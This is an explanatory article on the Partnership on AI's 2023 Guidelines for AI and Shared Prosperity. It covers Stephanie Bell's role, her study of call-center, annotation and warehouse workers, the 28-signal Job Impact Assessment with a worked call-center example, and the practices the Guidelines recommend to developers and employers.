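# Stephanie Bell and the Partnership on AI's Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity (2023)

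## Where did the Guidelines come from, and what was Stephanie Bell's part in them?

The *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* are voluntary tools for judging and improving how an AI system may affect people's jobs. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, civil society groups and academic bodies, released the first version in June 2023. The Guidelines contain a checklist of 28 signals of benefit or harm, and recommendations for AI developers, employers who use AI, policymakers, and workers and their unions.

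The Partnership on AI (PAI) has over 100 partners in 17 countries, according to *Rebecca Finlay*, Aspen Digital's profile of its chief executive. PAI's *Our Team* page has listed directors from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brookings Institution and the Ford Foundation. So companies whose products would go through the checklist help govern the organization that wrote it.

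Stephanie Bell joined PAI in 2020 as a research fellow. She had studied anthropology at the University of Chicago and earned a doctorate in politics at Oxford. She had also worked as a consultant, at McKinsey on the future of work and retraining, and at the Bridgespan Group on public education in the US. For her doctorate, she did fieldwork with a South African student movement seeking to reform public education. She studied how people combine everyday expertise with technocratic knowledge to argue for change, according to a speaker profile in JFF's *Horizons* (2025). She later pursued much the same interest at PAI, in her research on warehouses and call centers. When the Guidelines came out, she was a research scientist on PAI's labor and economy team. She now runs all of PAI's programs as its Chief Programs and Insights Officer, a post created around the start of 2024.

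Accounts of who wrote the Guidelines differ slightly. In the acknowledgements, the Partnership on AI credits three staff members, Katya Klinova, Bell and Sonam Jindal, guided by an outside steering committee. The introduction to a podcast interview, IMF's *AI that Shares the Wealth* (2024), describes Bell as having "led the creation" of them. When the Partnership on AI announced her promotion, it wrote that she "jointly led" the work, which fits the rest of the record better. Klinova headed the team and had led the project from the start. Bell edited its founding document, wrote its study of workers, and was the contact readers could email with questions about the Guidelines. Bell probably contributed most to the material on job quality and Klinova to the economics, though the three did not sign separate parts.

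### The committee and its funding

The Partnership on AI (PAI) announced its AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative in June 2020 with a call for nominations to a steering committee. It convened the committee that September. These dates come from the timeline in PAI's *Step 1*, the web edition of the Guidelines' opening chapter. The committee's members held nine sessions to settle a research plan, which PAI published in May 2021 as its Agenda. About two years of research and drafting followed. The committee worked through successive drafts from October 2022, and from March 2023 PAI checked the text with labor groups, companies and policymakers.

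By the time of release, the committee had 23 members. Two were academic economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. The labor members included Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation; Andrea Dehlendorf of the worker advocacy group United for Respect; and Reema Nanavaty of the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which organizes women in India's informal economy. Seven members worked for technology companies, two at Microsoft and one each at IBM, Intel, OpenAI, DeepMind and the robotics firm Intrinsic. Most of the others came from research institutes, civil society and business. PAI added a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any one member or organization.

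Klinova and Bell (2023) recalled in *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, a brief on the project's lessons, that the committee spent its first few months agreeing on a common vocabulary and a list of issues before anyone proposed solutions. This went more easily than they had expected, partly because every member was firmly committed to the project's goals. Getting a union adviser and an OpenAI policy staffer to guide the same text is an achievement. But the members had already accepted that someone ought to steer AI for the sake of jobs, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a skeptical employer would respond to the Guidelines.

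The Ford Foundation's Future of Work(ers) program funded the Initiative, including Bell's study. The group involved was fairly small. Korinek sat on the committee, served as the project's senior academic adviser, and helped draft the Agenda. He also acknowledged PAI's financial support for the economic framework on which the Guidelines build. He and Bell later argued in *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) that inequality from AI could weaken democratic institutions, which would then be less able to restrain inequality.

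### From targets to guidelines

The original plan was more ambitious than a set of guidelines. In the Agenda, Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, Bell, Klinova and their colleagues proposed "shared prosperity targets", verifiable criteria that AI companies would commit to meeting, either voluntarily or under pressure from regulators. The targets were modeled on carbon neutrality pledges, in which a company adds up its emissions and commits to bringing the net figure to zero. An AI company would similarly assess its effect on jobs and commit to making its products "good jobs positive". PAI traced the analogy to a talk Acemoglu gave in October 2019.

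Companies were already advertising their products as tools that "augment" workers, but PAI wrote that some of those products displaced workers or raised output through invasive surveillance. A target therefore had to be public and precise enough for anyone to check whether a company was making progress toward it. It also had to rest on the best available evidence and fit with existing standards.

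A company's effect on workers is hard to measure, and much of the Agenda consists of open questions about how to do it. A company could start with its own workforce, measuring how many people it hires, what it pays them, and what share of the value it adds goes to wages. It would have to do this separately for each category of worker, since executives' pay could otherwise hide what was happening to everyone else. It could then look at its suppliers, because AI companies often outsource data labeling to badly paid contractors, then at its customers, where a company that sells AI may have most of its effect, and finally at competitors and the wider economy. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that precise predictions get harder with each step outward, and asked whether some effects were too indirect to count against a company. Climate accountants face the same question over "Scope 3" emissions,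 which arise among a firm's suppliers and customers.

PAI was still planning targets in September 2022, when Bell's report promised "commitments and targets". A speaker biography, OECD's *Stephanie Bell*, describes her as leading their design. The Guidelines that PAI released in June 2023 work differently. A target binds a company to a result that outsiders can check. Someone who applies the Guidelines works through the signals, writes down which are present and who stands to gain or lose, and then decides what to do, with no required score or deadline. The Partnership on AI calls a signal "an early indicator, not a guarantee" and the whole analysis "not prescriptive". It also rejects the idea of a "net benefit" to shared prosperity, the kind of calculation that carbon neutrality relies on, because the people who gain are usually not the people who lose.

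Neither the Guidelines nor Klinova and Bell's brief from the month before gives a reason for the change. The Agenda's unsolved measurement problems would be enough to explain it, but that is an inference.

### Counting the demand for labor

The economic side of the Guidelines goes back to *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021), a paper from the same month as the Agenda. Klinova and Korinek wanted to give AI developers with no training in economics a way to work out whether a product would raise or lower labor demand, which is how much work employers want to buy from a group of workers at a given wage.

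They first showed why "augmenting" workers can either add or cut jobs. Suppose that software lets each worker at a firm produce 10% more per hour. The firm can now make the same quantity with roughly a tenth fewer people, and it may dismiss them if it cannot sell more. If it lowers its price and customers respond strongly, it may keep everyone or even hire. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, where labor is the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, employment changes by a factor of 1.1^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. With the same software, the firm takes on 10% more workers if the elasticity is 2 and sheds nearly 5% if it is 0.5.

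Their framework follows the effects outward from the firm in seven questions. Customer service chatbots were one of their two running examples:

1. Which workers does the system displace, and where? Here, customer service staff, with large centers in the US, India and the Philippines, mostly in formal jobs with predictable hours.
2. For which workers does it create demand? Engineers, salespeople and product managers. They are fewer, because one chatbot developer can serve many companies, and most need a degree.
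3. Will the company sell more because its product gets cheaper or better, and hire as a result? Perhaps somewhat, across all its departments.
4. What happens to suppliers? They lose some business in office space and workstations, but gain if the company's sales grow.
5. What happens to competitors? Lower prices may undercut them and lead them to cut staff.
6. What happens to businesses whose products go together with the company's own? Very little in this case. With driverless grocery delivery, the other example, small vendors outside the shops might lose passing trade.
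7. How do wages adjust once displaced workers look for other jobs? Pay for less skilled workers comes under pressure, and pay for AI engineers rises.

The later questions draw on the idea that productivity gains can create demand for workers. When a technology makes goods cheaper, or frees workers who then produce something else, society becomes richer, and people spend part of the gain on things that others are employed to make. This can outweigh the original loss of jobs if the gain is large and reaches consumers. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that don't meet these conditions, such as self-checkout kiosks, which take a task away from paid workers but save little. The Partnership on AI built this reasoning into the Guidelines, so an assessor may not count a productivity boost in a system's favor if the gain is too small or the company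 keeps it from consumers.

Klinova and Korinek concluded that the combined effects of chatbots would probably increase inequality. Their framework gives the direction and rough relative size of effects but no numerical estimates, and they acknowledged that effects through trade and global supply chains are especially uncertain. They also noted that the framework leaves out job quality. If AI replaced 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million that paid the same but were precarious and dehumanizing, labor demand would rise, but it would be hard to call the workers better off.

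### What workers told Bell

Bell's own research was on job quality. *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) describes how people in three occupations experienced AI at work. One group was data annotators, who outline and label objects in images and video to train machine-learning systems. Participants kept diaries in text, voice or video, and some then gave interviews.

| Group | Diaries | Interviewees |
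|---|---|---|
| Call-center agents, India | 20 | 11 |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 28 |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 | 8 |
| Total | 78 | 47 |

Bell's first theme is that executives and managers largely determine how AI affects a job. The Indian agents used software that monitored their calls and displayed advice, such as to speak more slowly or try a particular fix. Some employers treated the advice as optional, while others expected agents to follow it almost always or used the software's assessments in performance reviews. Agents in both groups had seen the software make mistakes, and those who could overrule it felt more in control of their service.

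She also found a good deal of appreciation for AI. A strong majority of the annotators preferred the new tools, which completed an object's outline once the worker had marked its corners, or carried the outline through many frames of a video. Call-center agents reported less eye and wrist strain now that software logged the details of each call. In some US warehouses, robots brought goods to workers who would once have walked 10 or 20 miles a day to fetch them, although a few people missed the exercise.

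Bell's third theme was the harms, which were mostly old ones made worse. One American warehouse worker described software that tracked her throughout her shift, including trips to the bathroom, and continuously showed her whether she was on pace. Her employer often fired people who fell behind. She and some of her colleagues said they gave up safe lifting technique to keep up their speed.

Fourth, AI was giving many of these workers less room for judgment, empathy and creativity, contrary to the common hope that it will take over the tedious work and leave people the interesting parts. Some annotators who had thought of drawing outlines as a craft now spent less time creating and more time "fixing" or "cleaning" the software's output.

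The last theme is that employers gain by involving workers early. One annotator thought of setting aside the images that the software got wrong and correcting them in a single batch, which would have saved everyone from constantly switching between tasks. The annotator had not told the managers or developers, believing that the job was to make the tool more effective and that such ideas fell outside it.

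A study of this size can show how a harm or a benefit comes about but not how common it is, and the sample was skewed. More than half of the diaries came from a single company, which had built the annotation tools and chose which employees received the invitation. Those annotators were testing the software without strict speed or quality targets, so they formed their good opinion of it under unusually favorable conditions. According to Partnership on AI's *Appendix 2*, Bell's team took precautions: participation was voluntary, the invitation went to personal email addresses, and the employer agreed to see only general themes. The team decided against recruiting through unions because they were rare or absent in the relevant jobs in poorer countries, and because union members might know more about workplace technology than their colleagues. The fieldwork ended in March 2022, eight months before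 the release of ChatGPT, so it covers little of what an office worker would now think of as AI.

Much of this went into the Guidelines. The signals about monitoring, lost autonomy and faster work all have counterparts in the diaries, as does the recommendation that employers recognize and pay for the extra work of correcting a system's mistakes. The most important borrowing concerns core tasks, the ones that matter most to a job's output and to the worker's sense of what the job is. The Partnership on AI reports that frontline workers appreciated systems that helped them with core tasks, and advises companies to seek productivity by automating the non-core ones. It cites a separate paper by Valentine and Hinds for the claim that automating core tasks goes with lower job satisfaction.

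Bell's evidence only partly fits the rule. Drawing outlines was surely the core of an annotator's job, yet most of the annotators were glad when software automated a large part of it. Some did lose the satisfaction of making something from start to finish. The rule is a reasonable guide to where trouble is likely, but an assessor would still have to ask the workers.

### What counts as shared prosperity

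The Guidelines' definition combines these two lines of work. For the Partnership on AI, an AI system advances a group's prosperity if it boosts demand for that group's labor, because most people in the world live by selling their labor. This definition excludes redistribution, such as a universal basic income. A change in labor demand can affect the number of jobs available or their quality. Job quality has six dimensions: human rights; financial, physical, emotional and intellectual well-being; and a sense of meaning, community and purpose. The Guidelines therefore define AI's impact on shared prosperity as its effect on the availability and quality of formal-sector jobs across groups that differ in skill, demographics or location.

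Treating job quality as an outcome of labor demand is a little imprecise. Workers whom employers compete for can bargain for better conditions, but the call-center agents Bell studied had better or worse jobs depending on how their managers used the software, with no sign that demand for agents had changed. The imprecision matters little in practice, because the checklist covers matters such as breaks and monitoring directly.

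The restriction to formal-sector jobs is more contentious. About 60% of the world's workers are in the informal sector, by Bell's figure, and in agriculture the share is over 90%. The Partnership on AI anticipated the complaint that it was neglecting these workers. In a note to the definition, it says that it is also concerned with informal work, and that the restriction is an accounting rule under which growth in informal jobs cannot make up for formal jobs lost to an AI system. Without this rule, a company could eliminate a thousand salaried jobs and report no change because a thousand people had taken up casual work.

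The rule is a sound answer to that abuse, but it does less for people who were already in informal work. Drawing on SEWA's experience with women farmers in India, Bell's report describes how companies that buy crops now use AI to draw up their contracts. Farmers used to negotiate from their own knowledge of soil, weather and past prices. Many now get take-it-or-leave-it offers for crops they have never seen grown, from buyers who do not share the analysis behind the offer, and the farmers bear the risk of a bad season. Their loss does not count under the definition itself because no formal job disappears, though an assessor might still notice the harm, since PAI asks users to repeat the checklist for suppliers' markets.

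## How does the Job Impact Assessment work?

The Job Impact Assessment is a checklist for one AI system at a time. It contains 10 opportunity signals (OS1 to OS10), features that suggest the system may help workers, and 18 risk signals (RS1 to RS18), features that suggest it may harm them. The Partnership on AI sets out three steps:

1. Go through all 28 signals, record whether each is present, and write down why. The assessor may mark a signal "not applicable" but may not skip it.
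2. Record who stands to gain and who stands to lose, by skill, location and demographic group, and how this might change while the system stays in use. People who gain at first may lose out later.
3. Do the same for upstream and downstream markets, to cover the suppliers, clients and competitors of the organization using the system.

Assessors should mark a signal as present if its likelihood is "anything but 'zero'" or if they are in doubt, so they don't have to estimate a probability. PAI gives the least guidance on the second step. It calls the exact method "highly case-specific" and asks users to help build a library of examples.

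### The 28 signals

PAI numbers the signals in two lists. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Opportunity signals | Risk signals |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Brings large, widely shared benefits (OS1); raises worker productivity (OS2); creates new paid tasks (OS3) | Eliminates a job's core tasks (RS1) |
| Pay and bargaining power | Supports an egalitarian labor market (OS4); raises the revenue share of workers and society (OS7) | Moves tasks to lower-paid or more precarious jobs (RS2); moves tasks to higher- or lower-skilled jobs (RS3); increases market concentration (RS5); relies on badly treated or badly paid outsourced labor (RS6); uses training data collected without consent or compensation (RS7); predicts the lowest wage a worker will accept (RS8); influences employment and pay decisions (RS17) |
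| Where jobs are and who gets them | Suits lower-income regions (OS5); broadens access to the labor market (OS6) | Moves jobs away from places with few others (RS4); discriminates (RS18) |
| Working conditions | Improves job quality or satisfaction (OS10) | Speeds up tasks without other changes (RS9); makes schedules less predictable (RS10); cuts into breaks (RS11); makes tasks harder overall (RS12); enables detailed monitoring (RS13); reduces autonomy (RS14); reduces mentorship or apprenticeship (RS15); reduces satisfaction (RS16) |
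| Worker participation | Responds to a need that workers expressed (OS8); involves affected workers in development (OS9) | None |

OS1 concerns the amount of work because consumers who save money can spend it elsewhere. Under OS4, a labor market is "egalitarian" if serving one more customer takes more of somebody's time. Recorded music is not egalitarian, since a singer can reach another million listeners with no extra work, and a few stars can take most of the market. RS3 covers shifts toward either higher-skilled or lower-skilled jobs. Higher-skilled jobs generally pay better, but the people who lost the tasks may be unable to get them. Lower-skilled jobs are easier to enter but may pay less.

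The last row has two opportunity signals for developers who consult workers but no risk signal for those who ignore them.

### Five signals in detail

OS2 asks whether a system raises workers' output per hour, especially in lower-paid jobs, without increasing strain. The Partnership on AI expects more productive workers to earn more, other things being equal, though it notes that pay and productivity have drifted apart in many countries. It adds three caveats:

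- The gain may go mainly to better-paid workers and deepen inequality, so the assessor has to record how it is distributed.
- It may displace people, unless lower prices or better quality lead customers to buy sufficiently more, or their spending elsewhere creates enough other jobs.
- It may come from making people work harder.

The assessor must mark OS2 absent if the gain is too small, is not shared with customers, or comes mainly from more intense work.

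*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) supports this caution. It compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to measure US workers' exposure to different technologies. Labor-saving technologies reduced the earnings of exposed workers in both blue- and white-collar jobs. Labor-augmenting technologies raised the total wages paid to affected groups, but mainly because employment grew, and individual workers fared differently.

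Under RS1, which covers core tasks, PAI considers it significant if a system eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. For example, if logging calls takes up a quarter of an agent's day but contributes only 5% of the value of the work, software that automates it stays under the threshold. Automating a task that takes up 5% of the day but contributes 15% of the value would exceed it. PAI doesn't explain why it chose 10% or how to work out the weights. Since the weights reflect only output, eliminating a task that workers take pride in may not trigger RS1, though the loss of satisfaction might fall under RS16.

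OS7 concerns workers' share of revenue, the percentage of an organization's revenue that it spends on wages and benefits. PAI suggests leaving out top executives' pay. If the share will probably grow or hold steady, PAI calls this "a very strong signal" that the system will advance shared prosperity. If it will probably shrink, PAI considers that an equally strong signal of harm. Yet none of the 18 risk signals covers a shrinking share. An assessor can record it only as a missing opportunity, so anyone who reads just the list of risks will miss it.

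RS8 is present if an employer could use the system to predict the lowest wage each worker would accept. If three couriers would make a delivery for $12, $15 and $18, a company that needs all three and offers everyone the same rate has to pay $18 each, or $54 in total. If software predicts each courier's minimum, the company can pay $45, and the two who would have worked for less lose $9 between them. The Partnership on AI (PAI) compares this to charging each customer the most they would pay. People accept some price differences, such as cheaper museum tickets for students, because the reasoning is open. Pay that varies by an opaque or constantly changing formula lacks that justification. PAI mentions a related risk for informal workers, such as Indian farmers who sell to crop buyers that use AI.

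RS13 applies to systems that monitor anything other than the pace and quality of work, such as workers' movements, their time at the computer or their messages to colleagues. Software that only counts the calls an agent completes does not trigger it, but may trigger RS9 if managers use the count to make people work faster. PAI warns that monitoring can cause stress, reduce privacy and autonomy, and discourage union organizing. It accepts that monitoring can have legitimate uses such as safety, but warns that employers can abuse even good systems where workers have little protection.

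### Reading the results

A risk signal alone does not mean that a company should abandon a system. But if there is no opportunity signal, PAI considers the system highly unlikely to advance shared prosperity and its risks unjustified.

Opportunities do not offset risks. Every risk needs its own mitigation plan, starting with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how hard it would be to restore what they had. A plan may remove the risk, reduce it or compensate the people harmed. If no effective plan exists, PAI sees a strong argument for changing the system or how the company uses it. Where groups' interests conflict, the group with the least decision-making power gets more consideration. For example, if a tool makes managers prouder of their work but raises injuries and stress among their staff, the harm to the staff gets more weight.

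### The dispute over net benefit

PAI bases its no-offset rule for AI on a principle from human rights. The United Nations accepts in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) that companies may do good works that support human rights, but adds that "this does not offset a failure to respect human rights". A company cannot make up for unsafe conditions in one factory by building a school somewhere else, because the injured workers are no better off.

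Many economists would add up the gains and losses. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which two economists proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's view that whether to pay is a political question on which economists, as economists, can hardly give an opinion.

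ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) makes the case for looking at the total. ITIF, a technology think tank, was criticizing a report on "pro-worker" AI by three MIT economists, but its argument also applies to the Guidelines. It holds that society gains when it can produce the same output with less labor, because displaced workers can do something else. It cites US figures showing that about 66% of workers who had lost jobs held for at least three years were working again, and that most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. It favors helping the rest through training and adjustment policies. About a third were not working when surveyed, though some may have retired, and a sizable minority of those back in full-time work earned less than before.

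Compensation is also harder than the Kaldor–Hicks test assumes. Equitable Growth's *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution* reports the economist Nathaniel Hendren's argument that moving money from winners to losers distorts the economy and so has its own costs. Once those costs are included, a gain that looks large enough to compensate everyone may be too small.

PAI does allow some weighing of totals. Under OS1, it suggests calculating consumers' gains per job lost, and cites US tire tariffs that cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job saved, which it finds implausibly high. It calls the size of the benefit needed to justify job losses "a political question", but requires a mitigation plan whatever the benefit. So PAI is closer to those who weigh totals than its rejection of "net benefit" suggests. A total can help a company or government decide whether to go ahead,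 and the no-offset rule concerns what it then owes the people who lose out.

The rule is most convincing for harms such as discrimination or invasive surveillance, which a benefit to someone else cannot excuse. It is less convincing when demand falls for one kind of work. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work, but this is hard to read as a right to keep a particular job. As a compromise, Korinek (2022) suggests in *How innovation affects labor markets* that companies that want to avoid hurting workers count workers' possible losses more heavily than their possible gains.

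### An invented example: the call center

A fictional call center answers customers' questions for other companies. It has 100 agents, handles 10,000 queries a day, takes in $10 million a year and spends $4 million on agents' wages. It then installs an AI system that answers 20% of the queries.

| | Before | AI, same volume | AI, prices down 10%, volume up 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
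| Answered by agents | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents needed | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Revenue | $10 million | $10 million | $11.25 million |
| Wages | $4 million | $3.2 million | $4 million |
| Workers' share | 40% | 32% | about 36% |
| OS2 (productivity) | | Absent | Present |
| OS7 (workers' share) | | Absent | Absent, unless wages rise 12.5% |
| RS1 (core tasks) | | Present | Present |
| RS12 (harder tasks) | | Present | Present |

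In both cases, the company handles 25% more queries per agent. If it keeps its prices and volume the same, it needs 20 fewer agents and its clients gain nothing, so the assessor marks OS2 absent. If it cuts prices by 10% and volume rises by 25%, clients share the gain and the company keeps all 100 agents. Volume has to rise by 25% to keep them all employed because agents now answer only 80% of queries, and 80% of 12,500 is 10,000, the original volume.

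Even then, workers' share of revenue falls from 40% to about 36%, because revenue grows and wages do not. To restore the share, the company would have to raise wages by 12.5%, or $500,000 a year. That would leave $750,000 of the extra revenue to pay for the software and any other new costs.

RS1 is present in both cases, since answering queries is the core of the job and the AI handles a fifth of them. But the result depends on how the queries are weighted. If the AI took only simple queries, and each counted half as much as a difficult one, the eliminated share would be 11%. If each counted two-fifths as much, the share would be 9%, just under the threshold.

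The AI works well because it takes the easy questions, but that is also why RS12 is present. Agents are left spending more of the day with angry or confused customers. If each remaining query takes 10% longer, the company in the second case needs 110 agents, or its 100 agents have to work faster.

In the second case, a manager who looks only at headcount will see no problem. A union negotiator can point out that the agents have harder jobs at the same pay and that their share of revenue has shrunk. The checklist records both facts but does not determine how large a raise would be fair.

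The third step of the assessment covers the effects on workers outside the company. If the additional 2,500 queries a day all come from rivals whose agents each handle 100 a day, those rivals need 25 fewer agents. Korinek works through a larger fictional case, a fast-food chain with 200,000 unskilled workers. Robots let the chain produce the same amount of food with 10% less restaurant labor. It cuts prices by 4%, and sales rise by 11%. The chain then needs as many unskilled workers as before, and its suppliers need about 2,600 more, but its competitors need about 16,500 fewer. If the competitors copy the technology, the total loss is 35,600 jobs, because the extra demand no longer makes up for the labor saved.

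### Is the test for presence too loose?

The weakest part of the method is the rule that a signal is present unless its likelihood is zero. Almost any AI system used at work has some chance of discriminating, reducing autonomy or making someone less satisfied. A careful assessor would therefore mark most of the risks as present for both a hiring algorithm and a spelling checker. Since every risk needs a mitigation plan, the company could have to write more than a dozen plans, many of them for remote possibilities.

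The rule's low bar is at least cautious for risks, but it favors the developer when applied to opportunities. Most products have some chance of raising productivity or creating a new paid task, so PAI's warning about systems with no opportunity signals will rarely apply. Read literally, the rule would even let the call center claim OS7 if a 12.5% raise were merely possible, although the description of OS7 is based on what the assessor expects to happen.

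PAI also describes the risk signals inconsistently. The Guidelines say that the signals indicate a system is "likely" to generate profit at the expense of shared prosperity, which does not follow if a non-zero chance is enough for a signal to count. The web edition, Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, says more carefully that the signals indicate a potential to impose undue costs.

Some signals do separate one system from another. Whether workers asked for a system (OS8) or helped develop it (OS9) is a matter of fact. RS1 has a threshold, and OS2 has conditions that rule it out. OS10 also has an exclusion: an assessor may not count safety software as an improvement in job quality if the company installed it to reduce injuries caused by its own AI performance targets. For most of the other signals, the useful information is in the written reasons and the record of who gains and loses. The number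 of signals present means very little, and workers would learn almost nothing from a company that published only that number.

The checklist is also of limited help in telling labor-complementing AI from labor-saving AI, a distinction PAI particularly wanted it to clarify. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Klinova wrote that good methods for telling them apart are hard to come by, and that PAI developed the Guidelines partly to help. In the call-center example, the same software eliminates either 20 jobs or none, depending on how clients respond to a price cut. The second caveat to OS2 contains the right question, but answering it requires an estimate of demand, which the checklist does not provide.

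PAI treats the Job Impact Assessment as only a first screen. In *Learn About the Guidelines*, it expects people to use the assessment to prepare for discussions about a system and to find effects that deserve deeper analysis, for which it suggests Korinek's method. Klinova and Korinek argue in *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* that the difficulty of predicting who will gain and who will lose does not justify ignoring the question.

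This is a reasonable defense of a loose test for risks, since missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But a screen also has to narrow down the questions that need a closer look, and the yes-or-no marks do little to help with that. PAI ranks risks by severity and then likelihood only at the mitigation stage. An assessor who roughly rated both for each signal from the start would have a much more useful list to take into a negotiation.

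## What do the Guidelines ask of developers, employers, policymakers and workers?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) recommends 15 Responsible Practices to AI-creating organizations, which develop AI systems (RPC1 to RPC15), and 17 to AI-using organizations, which deploy them (RPU1 to RPU17). It offers policymakers and workers shorter lists of "suggested uses". All of these recommendations are voluntary. PAI describes the practices as "starter sets" and the knowledge behind them as "still preliminary", because that knowledge came from early studies, comparisons with older technologies, and theories that nobody had yet applied.

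### Developers

PAI sorts the practices by the earliest stage at which a developer can adopt them:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Across the organization | Publicly commit to identify, disclose and mitigate severe labor-market risks (RPC1) |
| Throughout a system's life | Assess job impacts with affected workers (RPC2); plan mitigation with them (RPC3); treat data enrichment workers fairly (RPC4) |
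| Conception and development | Give workers a real part in design (RPC5); build what workers need and want (RPC6); build complements, not substitutes (RPC7); prevent discrimination (RPC8) |
| Before sale or deployment | Explain the system to workers (RPC9); disclose what worker data it collects and let them opt out (RPC10); let humans overrule it (RPC11); add safeguards where workers have little protection (RPC12); test for misuse (RPC13); leave room for sharing productivity gains (RPC14); ask customers to follow the Guidelines (RPC15) |

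The Guidelines call for data enrichment workers, who label, review and check data for AI systems, to always earn more than the local living wage and have a simple way to report problems. The Job Impact Assessment covers a system that works as intended, so it doesn't duplicate testing for misuse, which covers systems that fail or are abused.

Under RPC5, a developer has to involve workers from the moment it starts choosing what to build, teach them what the product can and cannot do, avoid confusing jargon, and give them genuine decision-making power. The matching opportunity signal, OS9, requires that workers have enough power to end a project if nobody can remove or mitigate its unacceptable harms, but RPC5 recommends only that developers take seriously workers' views on the need to end it. A company could therefore listen to workers' objections, carry on, and still claim to have followed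 RPC5. Involving workers is also difficult in practice because a developer usually doesn't employ the people its product affects. PAI recommends paying outside participants and including worker representatives where they exist, but it does not say who should choose the participants where there is no union.

Under the test that comes with RPC7, an AI system complements a group of workers if demand for their labor rises when the system gets cheaper, and substitutes for them if demand falls. For example, if software that helps nurses read scans drops to half its price, and clinics then offer more appointments and hire more nurses, the software complements nurses. If call centers employ fewer agents when chatbots get cheaper, chatbots substitute for agents, though they may complement the engineers who maintain them. Developers therefore have to apply the test to each group of workers separately,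 and PAI is most concerned about lower-paid workers.

This gives "complement" an exact meaning, unlike "augment" as marketers use it. But the developer has to predict how employers will respond to a price change before the product has a price. PAI suggests asking workers. They can say which tasks a tool would take over, but they have no special insight into whether cheaper service would attract enough customers to keep them employed.

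The economist Joshua Gans raises the same problem about a similar proposal for "pro-worker" AI. An AI teaching aid might make teachers' skills more valuable, or it might let many more people teach effectively, making those skills less scarce. Gans would start by looking for a market failure, such as a cost that prices leave out, as they once left out pollution. The uncertainty about how a tool will affect workers' skills is a good reason not to treat RPC7 as a rule whose breach anyone could prove, but a weaker objection to using it as a design question, such as when a developer chooses between software that drafts replies for agents and software that answers customers directly.

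RPC12 covers sales to places where workers have weak legal protection or little say. The Partnership on AI suggests license terms, careful vetting of customers, and geofencing, which blocks a product or feature in certain locations. It wants these measures to be narrow enough that workers still get the benefits. For example, a developer might sell warehouse software with safety alerts everywhere but disable the tracking of individual workers in some countries. Geofencing is a crude tool for this because a unionized warehouse and a non-union one may be on the same street.

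### When should a company disclose a risk?

PAI wants developers to make a public commitment on severe risks (RPC1) because they can often see those risks before anyone else. It asks employers for a similar commitment (RPU1), partly so that staff and job applicants can make informed decisions. The company should state how severe a risk must be for it to be disclosed, how it chose that threshold, and which outside parties it consulted.

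Alternatively, a company can disclose every risk signal for any system that passes a simpler threshold. PAI gives three examples:

- The expected return on investment is more than 10 times the outlay (developers and employers).
- The developer spent more than $1 million on training compute and data enrichment.
- A series of smaller systems has together cut an employer's costs or raised its revenue by more than 5%.

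PAI describes the developers' figures as purely illustrative and expects companies to set, explain and regularly review their own. The $1 million figure is now tiny compared with the cost of a leading model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. Their central estimate for Hailuo 02, a model from the much smaller Chinese company MiniMax, is $18 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that covers much more than training.

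So the threshold would cover nearly every major general-purpose model. But it could easily miss a scheduling or monitoring tool that a small firm builds cheaply on top of someone else's model, and such tools can do considerable harm to job quality.

The other two figures also measure money rather than harm. A $2,000 tool that saves $25,000 passes the return test even if it affects only ten people, while a $100 million system that saves $500 million by eliminating thousands of jobs fails it.

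To show that companies can reach the 5% threshold, PAI cites a survey in which about a quarter of respondents had improved their earnings before interest and taxes by 5% in 2021. But 5% of earnings is usually far less than 5% of costs. A company with $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs could raise its $10 million earnings by 5% by cutting costs by only $500,000, or about 0.6%. Many companies in the survey may therefore have fallen far short of the threshold.

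### Employers

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Across the organization | Publicly commit to identify, disclose and mitigate severe labor-market risks (RPU1) |
| From identifying a need to using a system | Stay neutral toward unions (RPU2); assess job impacts with affected communities (RPU3); plan mitigation with them (RPU4); give workers a say in choosing and introducing systems (RPU5); use AI where workers have strong protections (RPU6); treat data enrichment workers fairly (RPU7); prevent discrimination (RPU8) |
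| When choosing, buying and introducing a system | Buy what workers need and want (RPU9); have the expertise to vet systems (RPU10); prefer vendors that follow the Guidelines (RPU11); disclose what worker data is collected and let workers opt out (RPU12); explain the system (RPU13); provide human review and a grievance procedure (RPU14); test for misuse (RPU15); recognize and pay for extra work (RPU16); share productivity gains (RPU17) |

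Fourteen of these correspond to a practice for developers. The exceptions are neutrality toward unions, in-house expertise and pay for extra work. The only developer practice without a direct counterpart for employers is RPC7. PAI does not ask employers to prefer systems that complement workers to systems that replace them, although an employer's choices often determine which a system does.

Neutrality (RPU2) generally means that an employer does not campaign against workers who want to organize. PAI includes it because employers can have so much power over their staff that some scholars call them "private governments". Much else in the Guidelines depends on neutrality. For example, workers who risk their jobs by speaking up cannot contribute much to an impact assessment.

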